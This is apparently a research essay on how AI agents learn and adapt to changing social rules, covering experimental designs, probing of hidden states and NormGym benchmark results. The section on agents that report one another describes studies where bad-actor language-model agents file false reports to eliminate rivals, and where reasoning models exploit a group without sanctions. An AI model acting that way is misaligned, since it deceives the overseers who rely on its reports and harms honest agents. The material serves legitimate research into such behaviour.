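One experiment can combine a partial switch with transfer between roles. The berry world contains 12 colours of harmless berry, all with the same food value. For each population, the experimenter randomly divides the colours into sets A and B, with six in each. There are 924 possible divisions, so chance resemblances between particular colours should even out across populations. Agents take on the colour of the last berry they ate, and the payoffs are those of the berry world.

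The experimenter trains three groups of populations for the same length of time:

- In the fixed group, set A is always banned.
- In the whole-set group, the ban alternates between set A and set B.
- In the swap group, six colours are banned at any time, and each change lifts the ban on one colour and imposes it on another.

The agents in the last two groups have a memory and receive their latest reward as an input. The swap group is there to separate the effects of practice with change from those of knowing the two sets, because its agents have seen many rules change but have never seen the colours in a set change together.

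Every agent starts the test with set A banned. The experimenter then lifts the ban on colours A1 and A2, bans B1 and B2, and lets agents meet only these four colours. Half the copies of each agent meet them only as punishers and half only as eaters, until they respond correctly to all four. The weights stay frozen in the whole-set and swap groups, while the fixed group has to relearn. A habit learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would need 30 hits as a punisher, six for each newly allowed colour and nine for each newly banned one.

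The experimenter then freezes all the weights and tests the agent in single-object rooms like those of Köster and colleagues. Each room contains either a berry or a neighbour, and either can be any of the 12 colours, which makes 24 kinds of trial. Each trial ends with the agent's first act, before it receives any payoff, and a fresh copy of the agent starts the next, so nothing learned in one trial can affect another.

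The table gives the predictions for each kind of learner. "New" means the learner treats A colours as allowed and B colours as banned, and "old" means the reverse. The predictions for the networks in the other role assume that the same colours were banned and punishable throughout training.

| Learner | Four changed colours, same role | Four changed colours, other role | Eight untouched colours, either role |
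|---|---|---|---|
| Habit learner (fixed group) | New | Old | Old |
| Network trained on swaps | New | New | Old |
| Network trained on whole-set reversals | New | New | New |
| Rule learner with a list of banned colours | New | New | Old |
| Rule learner that chooses between the two sets | New | New | New |

To rule out general disturbance, the experimenter should give other copies of the agent a sham switch, in which they meet the same four colours but the rule doesn't change. Responses to the eight untouched colours could be scored as correct if the agent treats those colours as reversed after the partial switch and as unchanged after the sham switch. A learner that extends the change then scores 100 per cent in both conditions. A learner that keeps the old rule scores 0 after the partial switch and 100 after the sham switch, and one that guesses scores 50 in both. The last two have the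 same average, so the experimenter should report the conditions separately.

An agent that keeps its old response to untouched colours may still have a rule. A rule learner whose rule is a list sensibly changes only the entries for which it has evidence. The agent's responses to the eight untouched colours show how it groups colours, and the change of role tests whether it uses the same information for eating and punishing.

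One more observation could expose the limits of a network trained on whole-set reversals. After the partial switch, the network would hit a neighbour of colour A3 and earn 15 points, which means that A3 is still banned. In its training, this happened only when all of set A was banned. The network should therefore treat A1 as banned again, although nothing since the switch suggests that A1 has changed back. A learner with a list would keep A1 allowed and A3 banned.

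### Reading the rule from a network and changing it

Experimenters can also look inside an artificial agent. They record its hidden state, h, while it acts under each rule, and then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum that distinguishes the two:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both chosen so that s is positive when set A is banned and negative when set B is. If the probe works on new episodes, the hidden state contains information about the rule, but this doesn't show that the agent uses it.

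A probe that seems to decode the current rule may instead be decoding the last event. To check, the experimenter can fit the probe on agents that learned of the switch by hitting an A1 neighbour and test it on agents that learned of it by eating a B2 berry. If the probe works for both, it is more likely to be decoding the ban itself. The room and the visible colours should also be the same under both rules, because otherwise the probe may only be decoding what the agent sees.

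To find out whether the agent uses the information, the experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h − 2s·w/|w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. This reverses the sign of s and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. If one internal state guides both behaviours, the change should make the agent eat A berries, avoid B berries and punish B-coloured neighbours. With separate states, it might change only one of these. Fitting the probe only while the agent is punishing and applying the change only while it is eating makes the test stricter.

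In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this combination of reading and altering on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They used probes to find internal information about where the agent would move and push boxes. When they altered that information, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The method can therefore work on agents trained by reinforcement learning, although a plan for a box differs from a rule about other agents' conduct.

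Brown and Young did not run such a test. They accurately predicted each agent's preferences by simulating how a few hidden quantities would change during training, even for kinds of training they had not used to fit the method. But these quantities are part of their model of the agent, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to them. The evidence from monkeys has a similar gap. Hosokawa and colleagues cite recordings of prefrontal neurons that code a picture's category, which show that the information is present but not that the monkey's choice depends on it.

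Altering a network can also mislead, because a large enough change may push the hidden state to values that never occur in normal play and disrupt behaviour in general. The experimenter should therefore check that changes of the same size in random directions do not reverse the rule, and that the agent still moves and feeds normally. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the network may store the rule in a form that a linear probe cannot find.

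### A network that has learned to flip between two rules

A network trained on whole-set reversals would pass most of these tests. It would adjust with frozen weights and extend a change from two colours to six. It would respond correctly at the first encounter after an announcement if its training had included announcements, and it would carry a change in punishing over to eating if the two behaviours had always changed together. Altering one direction in its hidden state might well reverse both behaviours. It would probably fail only with a new altar colour or an exception such as A3.

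Sceptics can say that the network has only learned a complicated habit. Cecilia Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that nobody has made clear what distinguishes a mental representation of a rule from other mental representations. The standard examples of rules are written or spoken sentences. If a mental rule has to be a sentence in the head, researchers are assuming what they want to find out, and if it doesn't, it is hard to say what they are looking for. She therefore defines normativity by behaviour, including compliance, enforcement and commentary on what people may or must do.

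On Heyes's account, general learning processes that humans share with many animals are enough for early compliance and enforcement. Explicit rules come later, and people learn from others how to think with them. The foragers comply and enforce but cannot comment, so at most they resemble the early stage. Her argument implies only that compliance and enforcement are possible without rules, not that adults lack them.

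Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) offer a different deflationary explanation in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They propose that people act by completing patterns, as a language model continues a text, in answer to a question such as what a person like them does in a situation like this. If the foragers work the same way, the network has seen many sequences in which six colours change together and is just continuing the latest one.

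Leibo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of norm. Explicit norms, such as laws, can be put into words and operate through the current context, while implicit norms have become part of long-term memory. After an announced switch, the context could favour the new rule while memory still favours the old one. That conflict would fit the errors people made under time pressure in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment.

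The theory is meant to explain the same facts as reward-based theories, but more simply, so it gives no reason to expect the network to fail any of the tests. It also starts from individuals who have already absorbed a culture, as language models do from text, whereas the foragers start with random weights and learn from points. The network may produce its behaviour by pattern completion, but that wouldn't settle whether part of the pattern represents a rule.

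The argument that the internal state represents a rule rests on how the state works. Evidence about any one colour changes the state, the state then governs the response to all 12 colours in both roles, and altering the state alters the responses in both roles. The definition of a represented rule requires nothing more. These predictions don't depend on whether the state resembles a sentence. A thermostat setting, for example, controls the heating without resembling a sentence.

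This reply is convincing, but the network represents very little. Distinguishing a ban on set A from a ban on set B takes only one bit. Specifying which six of 12 colours are banned takes almost 10 bits, because there are 924 possibilities, and specifying a ban on any number of them takes 12 bits, because there are 4,096. A network that can tell only two rules apart represents which of them is in force, but it cannot represent a ban on A3 and B1 together.

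It is therefore more useful to ask how many rules an agent can represent than whether it represents rules at all. Experimenters can measure this by testing agents on exceptions, mixed sets and new altar colours and recording where they fail. The network trained on swaps would probably handle many more rules than the one trained on whole-set reversals, although it would do worse on the partial switch if experimenters counted only transfer to untouched colours.

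### Agents that track only the price of punishment

An agent might comply simply because it estimates the loss each berry will bring. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter defined a price as what people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. A driver who pays for parking may lose the same amount as one who is fined for blocking a fire exit, but only the second has broken a rule.

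Cooter argued that people respond differently to prices and sanctions. When an activity has a price, its cost rises gradually as people do more of it, so a small change in the price changes how much they do. A sanction makes the cost jump at the legal limit, so many people stay just within the limit, and a somewhat larger or smaller penalty makes little difference to them.

This pattern does not show that an agent represents a rule, because an agent that tracked only payoffs would produce it too. The payoffs jump at the limit, so an agent that maximises its reward will stop there without representing the limit as a rule. The foragers' choice is even simpler, because an agent can decide whether to eat a green berry just by knowing what one is worth on average, after allowing for punishment.

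An experimenter can separate a represented rule from fast relearning by giving a permitted berry and a banned one the same expected loss. Suppose green is banned, and scripted neighbours punish 90 per cent of those who eat it, so eating green loses an average of 31.5 points. Blue is permitted and no neighbour reacts when someone eats it, but the simulator deducts 31.5 points from anyone who does. An agent whose only experience of both colours is eating them will learn to avoid both.

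The experimenter then freezes the agent's weights and shows it a green neighbour and a blue one. An agent that has stored only the expected loss has the same value for both colours, so it has no reason to treat the neighbours differently. An agent that tracks violations should fire at the green neighbour but not the blue one. It could do this by associating green with its neighbours' beams, but recognising that a loss came from other agents is part of tracking a sanction.

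The experimenter can also change the penalty while keeping the rule the same. If the target of a hit loses 3 points instead of 35, eating a banned green berry earns 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.3 points on average, even when neighbours punish 90 per cent of offenders. Any agent that maximises its reward will eat the berry, whether or not it represents the ban. Compliance then can't show whether an agent represents the rule, but punishment still can, because the punisher's payoffs haven't changed. An agent that eats green berries but still punishes only those who eat banned colours has kept the classification, even though it no longer obeys the rule.

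## Language-model agents in communities with hidden rules

Unlike the foragers, which need millions of steps of training before testing, a language model is already trained. The experimenter leaves its weights unchanged while it acts, so every run is a frozen-weight test. The model can adapt only through its context, meaning the text and images it receives as input at each step. The context serves the same function as a meta-trained network's hidden state, except that people can read it. The experimenter can also prompt the model to state the rule and compare its answer with the real one.

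A program usually assembles this context by following fixed instructions, whereas a recurrent network learns during training what to carry forward. If the program leaves out an event, the model cannot use it later. An agent may therefore respond slowly to a rule switch because its context lacks the relevant events, not because of a limitation in the model.

### A newcomer in a café

In NormGym, the test world of Li and colleagues, a newcomer enters a grid laid out as a café. It has to reach one target, such as a seat or the counter, and then leave. At each step it can move one cell or wait. Simple planning programs control the other agents. All but one of these agents follow a hidden norm, and the exception takes the shortest route regardless of the norm. An agent that breaks the norm shows a red cross for one step. A newcomer that breaks it also loses 20 points, as many as it earns in total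 for reaching the target and leaving.

The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model cannot guess them from its training data. One requires everyone to leave through the left door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and another requires people to queue in a zigzag.

The newcomer interacts with the community for 200 steps. At every step it writes its reasoning, an action, its current belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. Li and colleagues then freeze the final belief and give it to the newcomer in six test episodes, three in the same café and three in a layout it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. They withhold the rest of the interaction record and arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without any violations.

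| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout (%) | Joint success, new layout (%) | Goals reached, same layout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the familiar café. The large models can evidently do the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly follows a norm once somebody states it, so its main difficulty is discovering the norm.

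The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it would be with 150 independent tests per layout, because the three tests for each norm use the same belief. If those three tests usually succeed or fail together, the results carry little more information than 50 independent trials, and the margin of error around 55.3 per cent is about 14 points.

The human figure shows only that people can solve the tasks, because Li and colleagues report the best result for each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. If every attempt either succeeded or failed, people who succeeded 41 per cent of the time would reach a best-of-four score of 88 per cent. A typical participant may therefore have done no better than Opus 5.

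Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, one design reached every goal in the familiar café. When violations and collisions were penalised, it reached only 10.7 per cent and spent more than half its steps waiting. An agent that stands still would score well on compliance before and after a switch because it breaks few rules. The joint success measure avoids this problem by also requiring the newcomer to reach its goals.

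### Learning from one's own penalties

Li and colleagues tracked how beliefs changed by having GPT-5.6 Sol score each stated belief from 1 to 7 against the true norm. Human raters agreed or strongly agreed with about 70 per cent of a sample of its scores. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off short of the true norm, even though the models kept breaking it and receiving penalties.

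Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw others violate the norm, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of anyone from another social group. Other agents made 173 such moves in that time without being penalised. The model revised its belief only when it was penalised itself.

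Part of this asymmetry may come from how the program builds the record. For each of the last ten steps, the record lists all the agents' positions, the newcomer's action and reasoning, and whether the newcomer received a penalty. It also keeps up to five older steps at which the newcomer was penalised. It does not list other agents' penalties, which appear only as crosses in the current image. The newcomer can therefore read about its own penalty many steps later, but it can read about another agent's only if it noticed the cross at the time and mentioned it in its reasoning or belief.

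In the case of the 173 moves, the newcomer had to notice that crosses were missing, because the record showed where everyone had been but not that nobody had been penalised for being there. An experimenter could test how much this matters by listing every agent's penalties in the same format. People who used the same interface reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both their own and others' violations.

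### Enforced rules and harmless habits

A newcomer could also obey a norm by copying its neighbours without working out what they punish. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two norms that banned a particular door. In one of them, it interpreted the pauses as a custom about queueing and giving way.

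By contrast, the newcomer agents in Wynn and colleagues' study copied harmless quirks along with the rule. They answered exam questions and could improve their answers by reading other agents' reasoning. The other agents shared their reasoning only with agents whose messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with an invented word, and otherwise replied "No response." The newcomers could not learn such rules from a memory of the last ten debates alone. They did better with a normative module, a separate component that edits their drafts to fit the community's norm.

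Some of these modules first write out the rule they have inferred. In one example, the rule was to include a certain symbol. The module's description named that symbol, but it also named a second symbol, the word "side" and an invented word, which were habits of individual agents.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. In one, a red cross appears on the offender immediately after the act, whereas in the other, a refusal to reply could be a reaction to anything in the message. Li and colleagues also chose norms that their model had already mastered, which made success more likely, while Wynn and colleagues used a small model as the newcomer and various larger ones in the modules. The evidence does not support a general claim that language models can or cannot distinguish norms from habits.

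Copying is a serious confound in rule-switching experiments. If the neighbours all adopt the new rule at once, a newcomer that copies them will appear to adopt it too. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) similarly objects to treating converging behaviour as proof of a norm, since different social processes can produce similar outcomes. To distinguish copying from tracking penalties, an experimenter could have the neighbours keep the formerly required behaviour as a harmless habit after the switch. A newcomer that copies them would keep it too, but one that tracks penalties could drop it.

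### Training a model to act and to judge

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, helped only a little. Li and colleagues compared four ways of training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17.

| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after (%) | Joint success in NormGym (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6 → 47.0 | 3.9 |
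| Choose a permitted action | 26.0 → 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4 → 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Choose actions and judge others' moves | 39.7 → 70.2 | 13.7 |

The untrained model had a joint success rate of 0. The combined training's 13.7 per cent is 7 successes out of 51 tests (three for each of 17 norms), so its advantage comes from only a few episodes. None of the training made the model much more likely to revise its belief after watching others.

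The model trained only to judge others comes closest here to testing whether learning to punish transfers to complying. It showed no transfer, but the test was unfair because the models trained to choose actions or pick norms had also practised on successful runs before the main training, and the judging model had not. It reached no more of its goals than the untrained model, so it may just have been bad at the task. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that learning to produce compliant behaviour is generally harder than learning to recognise it. The accuracy figures fit this, although guessing would get half of the judgements right.

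### What would probably happen after a switch

Li and colleagues keep the norm fixed throughout each episode and leave changing norms to future work, but their findings suggest how their newcomers would respond to a switch. A newcomer would probably add a new ban to its stated belief soon after it was first penalised for breaking the ban. It may not notice when a ban is lifted, because it avoids the act and learns little from seeing others do it without penalty.

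Unlike the habit learner, which learns only from its own acts, the language model can see what other agents do. If the ban on a door ends, the other agents can start using the door immediately, and a newcomer that learned from watching could drop the old belief without taking any risk.

Suppose a café has three doors and the ban moves from the bottom door to the left one. A newcomer that has been avoiding the bottom door will eventually leave by the left door and receive a penalty. If it adds the new ban to its belief without removing the old one, it will use only the right door and never be penalised again. Its joint success could then be perfect even though half of its belief is out of date.

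The record could help preserve the old ban. Ten steps after the switch, all ordinary entries from before the switch have disappeared, but the old penalties can remain. Suppose the newcomer has five of them on record when the rule changes and then breaks the new rule once. When that violation is more than ten steps old, the record will contain four penalties under the old rule and one under the new. The remaining four disappear only as the newcomer commits further violations, so they stay in the record longer if it complies with the new rule.

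The newcomer's latest belief is also part of its next input, and its recent reasoning may repeat that belief up to ten times. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulated societies of language-model agents. Relying on updates through the context made their behaviour "stickier to the initial norm", although the study offered this as an explanation of its results and did not test it separately.

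Some switches force the newcomer to notice that the old rule has ended. For example, if the rule changes from leaving by the left door to leaving by the bottom one, a newcomer that still uses the left door receives a penalty at its next exit. If it then guesses between the other two doors, it receives 1.5 penalties on average, including the first, before it finds the right one. If it instead sees which door the others use, it receives only the first penalty, and a newcomer that was already watching them may receive none. The number of penalties therefore helps to show which evidence the newcomer used.

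### Adding a switch to NormGym

The simplest design would extend the interaction to 400 steps and change the norm after 200. The programmed agents would adopt the new norm immediately, and one agent would continue to ignore all norms so that the newcomer could see violations. The experimenter would save the newcomer's belief just before the switch and at 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps after it, and test each saved belief as Li and colleagues do. With no further learning during the tests, the results would show how quickly the belief became useful under the new norm.

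A second set of newcomers would learn the new norm from the start, and a third would stay under the old norm for all 400 steps. To detect whether a newcomer still believes in a ban that has been lifted, some tests should place the target beside the newly permitted door. A newcomer that still avoids the door will take a longer route. Li and colleagues already record path lengths, so these tests need no new measure.

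Two further conditions would test why a newcomer keeps following an old rule. In one, the experimenter deletes the newcomer's stated belief and recent reasoning at the switch but keeps the list of penalties. In the other, the experimenter deletes the penalties but keeps the belief and reasoning. If the newcomer adapts faster in only one condition, the text deleted in that condition was probably slowing it down.

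The instructions also matter, because the newcomer has to infer the norm the group is following without any hint that it might change. Telling the newcomer that norms sometimes change would make it more like the Bayesian learner that expects change. It could then give old penalties less weight, since each entry in the record has a step number.

NormGym newcomers can move or wait but cannot punish, so the design would measure whether they change their own behaviour after a rule switch, but not whether they change what they punish. The experimenter could add an action for reporting a neighbour, or ask the newcomer at intervals whether another agent's move breaks the norm. The question is easier to add, but a newcomer might answer it correctly without being willing to punish anyone.

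### When the authority changes

A switch can also change who sets the rule. Sarkar and colleagues' normative module, an early design from 2024 built on GPT-4, kept a numerical weight for each chieftain in a farming community. Before acting, the agent predicted whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It gave more weight to chieftains whose views predicted the community's criticism. When several chieftains competed and the community followed the one who called for apples, an agent with the module picked apples at least 90 per cent of the time, while an agent without it often failed to settle on apples. Sarkar and colleagues repeated each trial only three times.

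They set the weights with the weighted majority algorithm, which in its standard form multiplies a source's weight by a fixed factor, such as one half, each time the source is wrong. The agent can therefore adapt to some switches much faster than others. If the trusted chieftain changes the order from apples to plums and the community follows, the weights are still right and the agent can switch at the next step. But if the community shifts its loyalty to a rival who has been wrong eight times, while the trusted chieftain has always been right, the rival starts with 1/256 of the trusted chieftain's weight. Their weights become equal only after eight steps in which the rival is right and the trusted chieftain is wrong. Any other factor gives the same delay, because each new mistake by one chieftain cancels an old mistake by the other.

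The module therefore suits a group whose authority stays the same while its rules change. An agent that had no module and relied on past criticism of apples and plums would have to relearn each order separately. Both claims are predictions from the algorithm, because Sarkar and colleagues changed neither the announcements nor the authority during a run.

### Agents that report one another

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that language-model agents may punish others to serve their own interests rather than to uphold the rule. They simulated marketers competing for votes on social media, chatbot services competing for users, and fishing crews sharing a lake. Agents could report one another for breaking the norms, and in the simplest version any report removed its target from the game. Each agent's prompt stated the norms, which never changed, so the experiment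 does not show how agents learn rules from sanctions.

Half of the agents in each run were bad actors, either instructed to win at all costs or fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Among the marketers and chatbots, the fine-tuned bad actors filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, fine-tuned bad actors mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt explain that overfishing harms everyone who shares the lake, whereas marketers gain from the removal of any rival.

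Accurate punishment is therefore weak evidence that an agent is following a rule. If the fishing norms changed to allow larger catches, a crew might continue to report heavy fishers because it still loses fish to them. An observer would then mistake self-interest for perseveration. An experimenter who wants to measure redirection should choose violations that neither help nor harm the punisher.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports. The most consistent, which came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, gives each agent a reputation:

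ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that a small language model has checked and upheld, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets how severe the penalty is. Each false report is penalised more heavily than the last, so an agent that lies regularly cannot keep its reputation by mixing in true reports. The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3, which is the reputation every agent starts with.

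After a rule switch, this formula would penalise honest agents that were slow to adjust. With k = 3, a value Ye and Steinhardt use to illustrate the method, and a checker that applies the new rule at once, an agent that files three reports under the old rule would see its reputation fall from 0.67 to 2/21, or about 0.10. It would then take seven reports from agents with that reputation to trigger one check, and each agent would need 36 upheld reports to regain its starting value. A community using this system could lose many of its enforcers just when it needed them to enforce the new rule. Ignoring rejected reports for a short period after each change would avoid this, but would also let dishonest agents file false reports during that period without losing reputation.

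Some agents may not punish at all if they must pay to do so. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language-model agents choose in each round between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that experiment, models trained to reason at length systematically chose the group without sanctions and exploited it. If such agents punished nobody after a rule switch, the experimenter could not conclude that they had missed the change.

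### Experiments in which a rule does change

No published experiment with language-model agents appears to have changed which behaviour the community sanctions partway through a run. Yehia and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed on authority and sanctions examined whether compliance recovers after enforcement stops mid-run. In their own simulation, pedestrians and drivers break traffic rules to escape a fire and obey them again once it is over. Because the agents already know these rules, the simulation tests whether they return to them but not whether they learn a new one.

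The closest experiments use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test in which the participant matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was correct. The matching rule changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) uses a version in which the rule changes after eight correct matches in a row, and participants know that it may change but not when.

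*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that models did not become more accurate with more turns under a rule, and kept applying the previous rule just as often. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for models that process images. Both papers appeared before Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so neither is a good guide to what current systems can do.

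*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) argues that the test is not too easy even for a model that can reread the whole game, because the record contains only cards and feedback, from which the model still has to infer the rule. A newcomer with a record of penalties must likewise infer the rule behind them. The study measures perseveration as the rate at which a model returns to a rule that feedback since the last change has already excluded. This measure is useful because it does not count a model as perseverating before it has had a chance to notice the change.

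A model that did well at card sorting could still fail to notice that a ban has been lifted. In card sorting, the participant has to apply some rule to every card, so using the old rule soon produces an error. But a newcomer to a community can keep avoiding a door that is no longer forbidden and get no such signal that the rule has changed.

### Does the stated belief drive behaviour?

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, so a correct statement in the context clearly can change what the model does, though it is not always enough. Even when told the norm, the model succeeded in every familiar-café test of norms about where agents may go, but in only 84.8 per cent of tests of norms about procedure or about sharing out doors, seats and space. After a switch to one of these harder norms, the model's behaviour could still be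 wrong after its belief had become correct.

A newcomer can also behave correctly with a belief that is mostly wrong. Opus 5 had the best score, yet 43 per cent of the separate rules in its final beliefs had no basis in the true norm, and another 29 per cent only repeated its instructions. In one case, it described the required queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Extra restrictions like these do no harm as long as the newcomer can still reach the goals. A correct belief may not be necessary, since one module that Wynn and colleagues tested edits messages to resemble the community's without ever stating a rule.

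The order in which a newcomer's behaviour and stated belief change after a switch would provide some evidence about whether the belief causes the behaviour. If the behaviour changed several steps before the belief, the belief would describe the change rather than cause it, but a belief that changed earlier could be the cause. Changes within a single step are harder to interpret because NormGym newcomers write their action before their belief, so a new belief can influence the next action but not the one in the same response.

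A stronger test is to edit the newcomer's saved belief. After a newcomer has learned to leave by the left door, the experimenter could replace "left" with "bottom" in that belief and see which door it uses. The neighbours should leave by all three doors equally often, so that the newcomer can't choose a door by copying them. During the interaction phase, the experimenter would also have to edit the newcomer's recent reasoning, which may mention the left door many times, but could leave its list of penalties unchanged. If the newcomer followed the edited belief despite its own record of penalties, it would be relying more on the stated belief than on the evidence for it.

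The experimenter could then show the same newcomer a neighbour leaving by the left door and ask whether to report the neighbour. If changing one word of that sentence altered both which door the newcomer used and whether it would report the neighbour, the sentence would meet the definition of a represented rule. The rule would be stored in the context, where anyone could read it, rather than in the network's weights.
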